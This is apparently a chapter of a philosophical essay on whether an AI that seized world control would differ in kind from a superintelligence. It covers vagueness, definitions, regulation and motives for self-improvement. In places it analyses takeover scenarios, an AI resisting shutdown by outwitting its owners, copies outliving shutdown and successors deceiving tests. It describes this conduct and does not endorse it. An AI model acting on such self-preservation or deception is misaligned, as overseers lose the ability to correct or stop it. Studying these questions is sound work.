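Humans and other animals have the only minds of different levels that anyone has been able to study, and people have long argued about how they differ. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin wrote that the difference between humans and the higher animals, though great, "certainly is one of degree and not of kind". He found memory, curiosity, imagination and some power of reasoning in other species. He also argued that the mental gap between a very simple fish and an ape, which countless intermediate creatures fill, is wider than the gap between an ape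 and a human.

Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli replied in a 2008 article, *Darwin's Mistake*. They accept that human brains evolved from those of other apes, and that animals learn and solve problems in sophisticated ways. But they argue that only humans reason about relations in the abstract, apart from how things look. Pigeons and baboons, for example, can learn to sort displays of many icons by whether the icons are all the same or all different. They do worse when a display contains only a few icons, which suggests that they respond to how varied it looks. A person who has the idea of sameness can apply it to two icons as easily as to sixteen. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli think that a similar limit explains why other animals don't draw analogies or reason about hidden causes as people do. Several commentators disagreed in responses that the journal printed alongside the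 article, and the dispute continues.

A long series of small changes can still produce a new ability, so Darwin's intermediate creatures don't settle whether greater intelligence is a difference of degree or of kind. For example, the agent that learns to alternate its actions differs from the basic learner by one extra column in a table. Similarly, someone could observe every evolutionary step from fish to human and still conclude that abstract reasoning began along the way.

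Abilities that seem all or nothing can often be achieved in part. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, proposes three nested levels of intelligence. An agent with immediate intelligence chooses the best action for its goals here and now. Cumulative intelligence adds learning over a lifetime, and full-spectrum intelligence adds language, self-awareness, planning and much else, in a list that Rosenbloom admits is somewhat ad hoc. Each level is an ideal that a system can approximate, even though the levels seem to differ in kind. Most machine learning systems finish learning before they start work, so they only partly achieve lifelong learning. Such a system falls between the first two levels, and its makers could move it up gradually.

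If Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli are right, there has been at least one break in the history of minds. That wouldn't mean there is another between us and more intelligent minds. But it would be a problem for Chalmers's comparison with the mouse, because the difference between two scores can't show that the human has an ability the mouse lacks altogether.

### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn gives a reason to expect a difference of kind between human intelligence and greater intelligence. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never allow it to grasp that property or theory. A rat may be closed to what a monkey understands, and a monkey to what a human understands. McGinn sees no reason why the series should end with us. He believes that humans are closed to whatever property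 of the brain explains consciousness, although that property is natural and another type of mind might grasp it easily.

If a superintelligence could understand things that the AI it grew out of never could, the two would differ in kind, and the no-break thesis would be false. It is much harder to say whether this would happen. We would expect centuries of failure to explain consciousness if humans were incapable of understanding the explanation, but also if the problem were just very difficult. People have also found ways around what look like fixed limits. Nobody can picture a seven-dimensional space, but mathematicians use notation to prove theorems about such spaces. McGinn could reply that notation only helps with concepts that people are able to form, and it isn't obvious how to test that.

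Closure is also relative to a type of mind, and an AI might be able to change its type. Humans can't rebuild the way their brains form concepts, but an AI might do so by rewriting its own design, perhaps without knowing beforehand what the change would let it understand. McGinn's argument is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that the two stages are alike than to the claim that one could turn into the other.

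### Whether people are already universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that human intelligence differs in kind from lesser intelligence, but that any greater intelligence would differ from ours only in degree. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that anyone can explain. Any computer above a fairly low level of complexity is universal, meaning that with enough memory and time it can run any program that any other computer can run. Deutsch takes the brain to be universal in this sense and thinking to be a form of computation. Any thought a superior mind could have would then be a program that a human brain could also run, with the help of notes and machines if it lacked memory or speed.

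He describes this as a jump to universality, and compares it to other systems that became complete through a small improvement. For instance, a set of symbols for a few words becomes an alphabet that can spell any word, which leaves no words for a better alphabet to add. On this view, an AI can exceed people in speed, memory and knowledge, but it can't have a better type of understanding, because no better type exists.

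Kevin Kelly's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, explains the weakness in arguments of this type. All universal computers are equivalent only if they have unlimited memory and time, and no real computer does. If an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person needs a day to work something out, the person would need more than 2,700 years, so in practice no one with a human lifespan could do it. A computer or person can also run a program without understanding it. A clerk could carry out every step of a proof by hand and have no idea what it proved. Deutsch claims that people can create and understand the explanations themselves, which goes well beyond the theorem about computers, and he has no comparable proof of it.

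If Deutsch is right anyway, his view strongly supports the thesis of degree, but only for an AI that is already a universal explainer when it takes power. An AI with human-level understanding would qualify, but one that won through a few crucial capabilities, such as hacking and persuasion, might still have to make the jump to universality. The less understanding a takeover requires, the more likely the AI that takes over would differ in kind from a superintelligence.

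### Strange intelligence

Other critics think the idea of higher and lower minds is a mistake. Kelly asks his readers to rank eight animals, including an octopus, a parrot and a squirrel, by intelligence, and says there is no scientific evidence for any such ranking. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but is very bad at most of what humans find easy.

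Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, turn this into a philosophical argument. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, much as Legg and Hutter do. There are many possible goals and environments, and a system can be good at some and bad at others. To get a single number, someone has to sort the tasks into types and decide how much each type counts. One such model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another, equally plausible model will always give a very different answer, as the small example of agents A and B shows.

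The argument would matter less if abilities rose and fell together, since any sensible weighting of them would then give about the same ranking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that this may be roughly true of the abilities that IQ tests measure in humans, but deny that it holds for other species or machines, which have different designs and histories. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman insight with errors few people would make. An image classifier, for example, might confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. On a linear view, such an error proves that the system is nowhere near human level. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare it to human susceptibility to optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

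They call intelligence a matter of degree along a huge number of dimensions, but reject a single scale. Their view still defeats the ordering thesis as a claim about every pair of minds. There may be no fact about whether an octopus is more intelligent than a parrot, or agent A more intelligent than agent B.

Some agents can be ranked without choosing particular weights, though. Suppose agent C earns 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in the three environments. It scores 0.738 with the first set of weights and 0.544 with the second, ahead of A and B both times. It would be ahead with any other positive weights, because it does better in every environment. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves accept some comparisons of this kind, saying that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

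An advantage like C's requires some limit on which tasks count. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent has such an advantage across all computable environments. For any two agents that behave differently, there is an environment that rewards one forever once their actions first differ and gives the other nothing. Such environments are of no practical interest, and Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds the full set too broad could consider only tasks of current and future human interest. Bostrom's definition sets a similar limit with the phrase "domains of interest". This brings human concerns into the measure, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would no doubt point out. But people only have to agree on which tasks matter, not on how much each one matters.

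Kelly doubts that any mind could be better at everything, because engineering always involves trade-offs and a general tool performs worse than specialised ones. This is a fair point about minds with the same resources, but a mind with far more computing power could be better than a smaller one in every respect, or could contain specialised systems. Chilson and Schwitzgebel have a more modest doubt. They expect people to keep some strengths for as long as AI has a different architecture, which would make a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense unlikely, though the "virtually all" in his definition allows a few exceptions.

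Comparing a ruling AI with its successor is easier than comparing an AI with a human. Genewein and colleagues note that software can be copied exactly, including its memories. An AI that built a better version of itself could therefore keep the old one and use it for any task the old one did better. Apart from the time spent choosing between versions, the combined system would do at least as well as its predecessor on nearly every task. We could then call it more intelligent without deciding how to weight different tasks, even if it had also gained a completely new kind of ability.

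## Why the line where superintelligence begins is hard to draw

Suppose an AI that already ruled the world kept building better versions of itself until the latest was clearly a superintelligence. The usual definitions don't pick out one version as the first superintelligence.

Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition does not specify how far above humans the AI must be, or on how many tasks. It also leaves open which humans the AI must outperform, what tools those humans may use, and how much machinery counts as one system. Any of these choices can greatly change where the line falls, even if the AI stays the same.

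### How far above humans, and on how many tasks

Suppose there are ten domains of interest, and we can express an AI's ability in each as a multiple of the best human's. Version 0 matches the best human in eight domains and is half as able in the other two. Each later version is 1.2 times as able as the one before in every domain. Version n then scores 1.2ⁿ in the eight strong domains and 0.5 × 1.2ⁿ in the two weak ones.

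"Greatly exceeds" might mean twice as able or ten times as able, and "virtually all" might mean 80% of the domains or 100% of them. The first version to qualify would be:

| | 80% of domains | 100% of domains |
|---|---|---|
| **Twice as able** | Version 4 | Version 8 |
| **Ten times as able** | Version 13 | Version 17 |

Version 4 is about twice as capable as the best human in its strong domains, but barely ahead in its weak ones. Version 17 is about 22 times as capable in its strong domains and 11 times in its weak ones. If the AI needed a month to build each version, two people who agreed on all the facts could still date the arrival of superintelligence 13 months apart, because one might choose version 4 and the other version 17.

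Real abilities are harder to measure than this. Being twice as good at persuasion could mean persuading twice as many people, or persuading the same number in half the time. Some domains also have a ceiling. Any careful adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no AI could greatly exceed humans at it. The number of domains is also arbitrary. If someone split each of the two weak domains into four, version 4 would be twice as able as the best human in only eight of sixteen domains, and would no longer qualify.

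There are similar disagreements about how to define AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) sorts definitions of AGI by which capabilities count and how broad they must be. Some definitions emphasise learning efficiently in new situations, some the range of human cognitive abilities, and others economically valuable work. An AI might do most paid work well and still be slow to learn in new situations.

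*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to differences in definition. Forecasts of superintelligence probably have the same problem. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that writers often use "AGI", "superintelligence" and "ultraintelligence" interchangeably. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the last term in 1965 for a machine that surpasses people in all intellectual activities.

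### Compared with whom, and with which tools

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) objects to the phrase "human-level AI" because it is unclear which humans and which capabilities it refers to. The same problem arises above human level. Chalmers compares an AI with the most intelligent human, whereas *Keep the Future Human* describes systems that could replace companies, nations or our whole civilisation. No individual could design and build a modern airliner, but large companies do it routinely. An AI could therefore be far more capable than any individual and still less capable than an aircraft manufacturer.

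For Genewein and colleagues, a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A group of this size is comparable to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. The system must also do the work about ten or more times faster.

The human standard is tied to the technology of 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without a fixed date, the standard would keep rising, and people could eventually match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. Experts with 2010 technology couldn't build one in ten years.

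A fixed standard matters even more when the AI rules the world, because it could reduce what humans are able to do. If it took away people's computers and closed their universities, the gap between them and the AI would widen without the AI getting any smarter. A shrinking population like the one in Sable's story would also lose many of its best mathematicians and engineers. If "superintelligence" meant being far more capable than the people alive at the time, an AI could become superintelligent just by making people less capable.

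But nobody can run this test, because it would require assembling 30,000 experts for a decade and forbidding them to use anything invented since 2010. Even much easier comparisons are often missing. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), existing efforts to measure AI don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

### What counts as one system

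Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances that work in parallel. An AI might then meet their standard through numbers alone. Suppose that each copy of an AI is as good as a human expert, and that a million copies run at ten times human speed. If the group of human experts has 30,000 members, the calculation is:

- Work the experts do: 30,000 × 10 years = 300,000 person-years
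- Work the copies do in a year: 1,000,000 × 10 = 10,000,000 person-years
- Time the copies need: 300,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.03 years, or about 11 days

Each copy on its own is only a fast expert, but together the copies could do a decade of a research field's work in under two weeks if the work divided perfectly among them.

Usually it wouldn't, because some steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones. The human group finished in ten years, so its longest chain of such steps took at most ten years. At ten times human speed, the copies might need up to a year for the same chain. Experiments could take longer still, because cells in a dish don't grow faster when the scientist thinks faster.

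A year would still be ten times as fast as the human group. But the AI also has to outperform the experts, which takes more than doing the same work sooner. Copies of one system would tend to have the same knowledge gaps and make the same mistakes, so the millionth copy might add very little on a problem the others couldn't solve. The case is weaker still if each copy is only as capable as a median human, which is what Genewein and colleagues mean by AGI. A million people of average mathematical ability wouldn't necessarily find a proof that requires exceptional talent.

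Many copies working together can sometimes produce better answers than one copy could alone, though. They could try many approaches, check one another's results and keep the best. This should work well where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as with mathematical proofs that a computer can verify, but less well in long-term political strategy, where nobody can be sure for years whether a plan was good. The same million copies might therefore look superintelligent in some domains and not in others.

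Even with only one model, it can be unclear where a system ends. A model usually works inside a harness, software that passes information to it, carries out its actions and helps manage its memory. A model that would lose track of a long task on its own might finish it if the harness stored its notes and returned them when needed.

Whether the AI can do the task then depends on whether we count the harness as part of the AI. To compare two models, we would want to test both with the same harness. But if we want to know what an AI could do in the world, its performance with the best available harness might matter more, because its operators would presumably use that one.

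### Attempts to draw the line

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues published in 2023, rates AI systems by comparing them with people. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, describes the levels:

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equivalent to unskilled humans |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
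| 3. Expert | 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans |

A system can reach a given level either in a narrow domain or in general. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces examples that put the chess program Stockfish and the protein-structure program AlphaFold at level 5 for narrow tasks. A general system at level 5 would be an artificial superintelligence.

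Percentiles make the lower levels fairly precise, but once an AI is better than everyone, no percentile can show how much better it is. Level 5 therefore has nothing that corresponds to "greatly" in Bostrom's definition. In the example with ten domains, version 1 already beats the best human in eight, and version 4 does so in all ten. If eight domains are enough for a general system, superintelligence begins at version 1, sixteen versions earlier than on the strictest reading of Bostrom's definition.

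The levels also divide systems into narrow and general, with nothing in between. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise this and propose five levels of generality instead. More levels better describe systems that are good at some things and bad at others, but they also add boundaries, and someone still has to decide how many tasks an AI must master to cross each one.

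Genewein and colleagues mention an alternative to their own standard, "human obsolescence", which avoids asking how many times better than humans an AI must be. Under this alternative, an AI would be superintelligent if it performed virtually the same alone as it did with help from a large group of humans. This would put the line higher, potentially much higher if people could keep adding something useful by working with AI. A world-controlling AI could meet this standard while still needing people to lay cables or repair power stations, because the comparison concerns intelligence and not physical labour.

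They decide against this definition because it invites the mistaken idea that humans would have no role left. Even if people could add no useful thinking, getting results that humans find worthwhile would still require people. The definition also doesn't remove the vagueness, since someone would have to decide what counts as "virtually" the same.

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, tries to replace words like these with numbers. Przemyslaw Chojecki's scale runs from fixed automation, AAI-0, to superintelligence, AAI-5. To reach AAI-5, an AI must pass six tests, which he calls gates:

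- It outperforms teams of human experts, or the best existing automated systems, by a statistically significant margin in every family of tasks.
- The rate at which it improves itself, for a given amount of resources, isn't falling in at least 80% of the families and falls only slightly in the others.
- It scores at least 0.9 out of 1 for coordination, for the accuracy of its beliefs about the world and, where relevant, for physical action.
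- It scores at least 0.9 for the amount of good work it does per dollar.
- It scores at least 0.8 for innovation, which depends on how often it adopts useful new tools and successfully revises itself.
- Its overall score is at least two fixed steps above the one for full AGI.

The gates are much more exact than a phrase like "greatly exceeds", but they don't always measure the same thing. The margin in the test against experts is:

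m = (q_A − q_H) / (s / √n)

Here q_A and q_H are the average scores of the AI and the experts, s is the standard deviation of the difference between their scores from task to task, and n is the number of tasks. Chojecki suggests that m should be at least 2. But m indicates how confident we can be that the AI is better, not how much better it is. Suppose the AI averages 0.81, the experts average 0.80 and s is 0.1. With 25 tasks, m is 0.5 and the AI fails. With 900 tasks, m is 3 and the AI passes, although its lead is still only 0.01.

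The gates for self-improvement cause a different problem, because a superintelligence that had reached the limits of what is physically possible could not keep improving. It might then fail some of the gates and lose its AAI-5 status without becoming any less capable. Chojecki's scale partly measures whether an AI is improving, whereas Bostrom's definition depends only on its current capability.

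Chojecki requires evaluators to publish the margins and step sizes in advance, so nobody can move the line after seeing a system's results, as they could with an informal definition. But another evaluator could publish different numbers, and the scale provides no way to tell which are right.

Better measurement alone may not produce agreement. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that if the same system can meet or fail a definition of AGI depending on how the definition is turned into a test, the concept is contested and not merely immature. It adds that AI companies use definitions that fit their plans and that have different commercial and regulatory consequences. A company might want to announce superintelligence early to attract investors, or late to avoid a ban.

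### The sorites paradox

Philosophers have discussed vague boundaries since antiquity, usually through the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. People credit it to Eubulides of Miletus, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, so it appears to follow that no amount of sand is a heap.

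There is a similar puzzle about superintelligence. A 20% improvement is fairly large, so let each version in the earlier example be only 0.1% more able than the last. The argument then goes:

1. Version 0 isn't a superintelligence.
2. If a version isn't a superintelligence, making it 0.1% more able doesn't turn it into one.
3. Therefore, version 3,000 isn't a superintelligence.

The conclusion is absurd, because version 3,000 would be about 20 times as able as the best human in eight domains and 10 times as able in the other two. But both premises seem true, and the argument does nothing except apply the premise about small improvements 3,000 times. With these smaller steps, the four readings of Bostrom's definition put the line at versions 694, 1,387, 2,304 and 2,998.

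Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson in his 1994 book *Vagueness*, think there is a sharp line but nobody can know where it is. On this view, one of those 0.1% improvements produces the first superintelligence, so the premise about small improvements is false. The way people use a word determines its boundary, but the relationship is too complicated for us to work out where the boundary lies. If people had used the word slightly differently, the line would have been somewhere else, so even a correct guess would be luck rather than knowledge.

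Epistemicism has the advantage of keeping ordinary logic, in which every version either is or isn't a superintelligence. But it is hard to believe that our use of the word puts the line at version 1,412 rather than 1,413, particularly when researchers don't agree on a definition. Epistemicists would reply that this is hard to believe only because we expect to be able to find any line that exists.

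Supervaluationists deny that there is such a hidden line. Kit Fine developed the view in a 1975 paper, *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*. In this view, a vague word has many acceptable precise meanings, and a sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose the four readings of Bostrom's definition are the only acceptable ones. Then version 500 isn't a superintelligence, version 3,000 is, and it is neither true nor false that version 1,500 is one.

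The premise about small improvements is false on this view too. Each reading of "greatly" has a first superintelligent version, so it is true that there is a first one, even though no particular version can truly be called the first. Many people find that strange. It is also unclear which readings are acceptable. If twice as able counts as "greatly" more able, 1.99 times as able presumably does too, so the range of borderline cases has no sharp boundaries either.

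Degree theorists say that truth comes in degrees between 0 and 1. "This version is a superintelligence" might be completely false of version 693, completely true of version 2,998, and slightly truer with each version in between. If its truth rises evenly, each step adds only about 0.0004. Each use of the premise about small improvements is therefore almost completely true, but the small errors add up over the argument until the conclusion is completely false.

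Theories in which truth comes in degrees fit naturally with the idea of a gradual approach to superintelligence. But they require exact degrees, and there seems to be no reason for "version 1,500 is a superintelligence" to be true to degree 0.35 rather than 0.36. The first version for which such a sentence is completely true would also mark another sharp line. In many of these theories, "version 1,500 is a superintelligence and also isn't one" is partly true, although most people would call it a contradiction.

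### Why a blurry line doesn't mean there is no difference

There can be a real difference between a superintelligence and the AI it grew out of even if nothing marks the point where superintelligence begins. Day and night are different, though no particular second separates them. Many differences that are too small to matter individually can add up to a huge one. Under all three theories of vagueness, version 3,000 is a superintelligence and version 0 isn't, whatever the status of the versions in between.

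A blurry line also doesn't show that the difference is only one of degree. An AI might gain a new kind of understanding at one particular version, perhaps through something like Deutsch's jump to universality, while people still disagreed about whether it was a superintelligence. The vagueness of the word "superintelligence" is therefore very little evidence for the no-break thesis, which is a claim about minds.

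Genewein and colleagues think exact thresholds are unnecessary because the Legg-Hutter score is continuous and a superintelligence would be far above a human-level AI. That is reasonable when comparing two systems that are far apart, but an AI that ruled the world might be anywhere between them. If it was only about as capable as a good engineer, it would clearly have to improve a great deal to become superintelligent. If it was like version 1,500, there might be no answer to whether it became superintelligent before or after taking power.

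### What a rule-maker can do with a vague boundary

Laws often have to draw a precise line where there isn't a natural one. Nobody suddenly becomes mature enough to vote on their eighteenth birthday, but a fixed age is much easier to apply than a judgement about each person's maturity. Rule-makers can draw a precise line for AI too, as long as they base it on something people can check.

Public proposals about superintelligence have so far mostly used vague words. In October 2025, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing it and later gathered almost 65,000 signatures. In Asia Times, one signatory describes superintelligence as systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025)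 describes it as AI "vastly more capable than humans". In the original example, a significant lead might begin at version 4 and a vast one at version 17.

This isn't a serious problem for a petition, because people can agree that the clear cases should be illegal without agreeing about the borderline ones. A law has to be more exact, since developers need to know in advance what they aren't allowed to build. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) covers a ban proposed in the US Congress in September 2026. Courts and regulators could enforce any such ban much more easily if it used a more definite standard than "significantly" or "vastly".

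The US government has since made the word "superintelligence" less informative. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the order tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and for now gives the new term the same meaning as the old one. The definition, from U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define, which could include a program that recommends films.

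The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition, but only an act of Congress could change the existing one, as Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* explains. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports Trump as saying that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would make the term mandatory. If it did so without a narrower definition, investors couldn't tell from the term whether a company had built anything unusually capable.

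The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on the same day as the order, mostly avoids the problem because its measures don't depend on deciding whether a model is superintelligent. The companies voluntarily commit to internal controls, a team that checks those controls, outside auditors and oversight by a committee of each company's board (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*). According to Arnold & Porter, the accord states that every company training and deploying frontier models, the most advanced ones, should adopt these measures. But the accord doesn't specify a single testing method, so the companies may still measure the risks differently (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

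Another option is to regulate something developers can count. *Article II* of a draft treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* covers precursor steps towards superintelligence as well as superintelligence itself. It measures the scale of training by the number of mathematical operations a computer performs. For computers that use different number formats, developers must count the operations both as they are and converted to a standard 16-bit format, then use the higher total.

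A limit on operations is easy to state and can apply before anyone knows what a system will be able to do. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that training efficiency improves about threefold per year. If that continued for three years, developers could use the permitted amount of computation to build a system that would need 27 times as much today. The authorities would have to keep lowering the limit for it to mark the same level of ability.

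Developers also set thresholds for individual dangerous capabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that Anthropic's safety policy treats the ability to carry out AI research autonomously as a reason for stronger protections. OpenAI's highest level for cyberattack capabilities is "Critical". These thresholds are vague too, but evaluators can test whether an AI can break into a well-defended network without first agreeing on how many domains there are or how much each matters.

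If wrongly treating a model as safe would be much worse than a few weeks of unnecessary precautions, it makes sense for a developer to apply stricter controls before it is sure that the model has crossed a threshold.

A legislature could use the same reasoning to choose between readings of a vague word. If failing to stop a superintelligence might be catastrophic, restrictions could begin once a system counted as a superintelligence on at least one reasonable reading, which would be version 4 in the original example. Because people need fair warning of criminal penalties, the legislature might not apply those until a system counted as one on every reasonable reading, at version 17. Developers of the versions in between could face inspections or have to prove that their systems were safe.

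But even a clear rule about superintelligence could miss an AI that could take over the world with only a few of Sotala's crucial capabilities. If the rule required superhuman performance in virtually all domains, such an AI might never come close to meeting it. Thresholds for single capabilities would be more likely to catch it, if evaluators tested for the right capabilities and considered what the AI could do with many copies of itself and the best available harness.

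## Why an AI would keep improving itself, before and after it holds power

An AI that ruled the world would become a superintelligence only if something drove it to keep improving. Before a takeover, much of that drive comes from people. Developers improve AI systems, whether or not the systems have goals of their own, because customers pay for better ones and because rival companies and states are improving theirs. An AI with goals may also have its own reasons to improve. A takeover would remove most of the outside pressure, so whether the AI kept improving would depend mainly on its own reasons.

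### Pressure from developers and rivals

Scientists have started to pursue recursive self-improvement publicly, and leaders of AI companies now discuss it openly, according to the EA Forum post *Is research into recursive self-improvement becoming a…*. A company that wanted to hold back would worry about its competitors. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, compares the situation to an arms race, in which leading American firms justify continuing by saying that competitors in China would do so anyway.

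Competition also affects what kind of AI companies build. The researcher Eric Drexler has argued that specialised AI tools could take over more and more of AI research until the whole process was superhumanly intelligent, without any agent making long-term plans. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) contrasts this with the worry, held by Bostrom and others, that competing organisations might be unable to resist turning safe tools into general agents, because an AI can help people more when they hand over more tasks to it.

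### The instrumental argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) thinks that almost any AI with goals would try to improve itself, and he calls this tendency a drive. Bostrom (2012) makes a similar argument in *The Superintelligent Will* but prefers to speak of instrumental reasons, which are reasons to do something because it helps with something else. He points out that people don't have a drive to fill in their tax returns, but most do it to avoid trouble.

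The argument has four premises:

1. The agent has a goal that extends into the future.
2. For almost any such goal, a more capable agent is more likely to succeed.
3. The agent can foresee this, and can find some way to become more capable.
4. The agent takes the actions that it expects to serve its goal best.

The agent will therefore try to become more capable unless the drawbacks or risks outweigh the benefits. This holds even if its goal is trivial, such as counting the grains of sand on an island. Bostrom thinks that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with any final goal, so we can't assume that an AI would abandon such a goal as it got smarter.

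Omohundro emphasises that an AI benefits forever from an improvement to itself. Suppose an AI spends 100 days finding a change that lets it do 1% more work per day. It needs 10,000 days, or about 27 years, to make up the lost time. But over a thousand years, it gains the equivalent of about 3,650 days of work. Omohundro also doubts that designers could prevent self-improvement by forbidding it. In *AGI-08 Talk*, published in 2009, he suggests that an AI averse to editing its own code might build other agents to do the computations it couldn't do itself.

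The second premise has exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for more intelligence of its own, and Bostrom notes that intelligence also takes time and computing power to acquire. His example from nature is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds the case of an AI whose goal is to be as unintelligent as possible.

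*Instrumental Convergence?* challenges the premise more broadly, concluding that if we picked an agent's desires at random, we shouldn't think it more likely than not that the agent would make choices that promote its own cognitive enhancement. This is a serious objection to the claim that an AI with almost any goal would improve itself. But developers train AI systems to complete difficult tasks rather than picking their goals at random, and more ability helps with most of those tasks. The instrumental argument is therefore stronger for the AIs people are likely to build than for possible agents in general.

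The reason to self-improve is even stronger for an AI in danger, such as the young AI that Turchin and Denkenberger describe. Its final goal, such as counting grains of sand, might take very little intelligence, but it can't pursue that goal after its owners switch it off. If it can only prevent this by outwitting them, it has a reason to improve that has almost nothing to do with the goal itself.

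### Why an AI might refuse

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to. People worry that an AI more capable than they are could pursue goals that conflict with theirs. An AI that created a more capable AI would face the same danger. Salib writes about what AIs would "fear", but his argument only requires them to act as if they had fears.

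He imagines an AI that makes paper clips and builds a more capable AI to collect steel for it. The new AI starts taking apart the old one's hardware. Giving both AIs the same goal might not help. If each earns reward only for the paper clips it makes itself, they compete for metal, and the more capable one wins.

The two could instead share a reward based on the same count of paper clips. But an AI can learn to pursue something that only correlated with reward during training, a problem called goal misgeneralisation. In an experiment that Salib describes, researchers trained an AI to open chests, using one key for each. During training there were always more chests than keys, so every key was useful. The researchers then gave the AI twice as many keys as chests, and it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

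Something similar could have happened to the paper clip AI. Perhaps it learned to value bending metal into paper clips because bending earned the reward. Its successor might discover that casting them is faster and learn to value casting instead. The successor would make more paper clips but would fail by the first AI's standards.

Whether an AI would see this in time depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and making sure that an improved version shares its goals. If it can preserve its goals before it recognises the risk, it improves itself as far as it can without pausing. Salib thinks an AI will most likely recognise the risk first, then become able to improve itself, and only later learn to preserve its goals. Most people can understand why a smarter AI might be dangerous, but few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody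 has solved alignment, the problem of giving a capable AI the goals its makers intend. He therefore predicts progress will stall for a time when AIs reach roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

The prediction doesn't cover tools that aren't aware of their own goals. People could use such tools to speed up AI research, and the tools would have no reason to object.

### Tools, copies, edits and successors

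How much an AI risks its goals depends on how it tries to become more capable. Improving its tools, such as its chips, robots and ordinary software, is probably safest because it leaves the AI's own design alone. Salib accepts that faster hardware would be a relatively low-risk form of self-improvement, but he thinks an AI might have to build a semiconductor factory, which people could notice and stop. He also suggests that a mind running at very high speed might develop new priorities because everything around it would seem so slow. Everitt and colleagues mention another risk, that a system made only of specialised tools might start to behave like an agent.

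Exact copies begin with the same goals as the original, but those goals might refer to whoever has them. If an AI wants to bend as much metal as possible itself, each copy wants the metal for its own use. Salib expects such goals to be common, because training usually rewards a system for what it does, not for what others do. Even copies with a shared goal might collectively do things that none of them intended, as members of large organisations often do. Everitt and colleagues also point out that copies on other machines could keep running after someone shut down the original. They are thinking of human operators, but an AI that tried to recall its own copies might have the same problem.

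Editing its own design is riskier. In current systems, any goals an AI has learned are spread across billions of numbers that are very hard to interpret, so an AI editing them could change a goal by accident. It couldn't rely on undoing the mistake, because the new version would want to keep its new goals. Salib doubts that an AI could stop just before its goals changed unless it had learned to interpret those numbers and could monitor them closely.

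A successor could have a completely different design, which allows the largest gains but gives the least assurance that it will share the old AI's goals. The old AI needn't object to being replaced if the goals carry over. Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping the same goals may matter more than keeping the same body or memories. Building a successor has one advantage over self-editing, because the old AI is still there to test it and can delete it if it fails. But a successor worth building might be clever enough to pass the tests by deception.

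These differences weaken Salib's argument. Long before an AI could redesign itself safely, it could run faster, use more processors or adopt algorithms it could prove safe. An AI with a simple goal written explicitly into its code would know exactly what it had to preserve. Salib can reply that AIs built with current methods don't have goals like that, but AIs built with different methods might.

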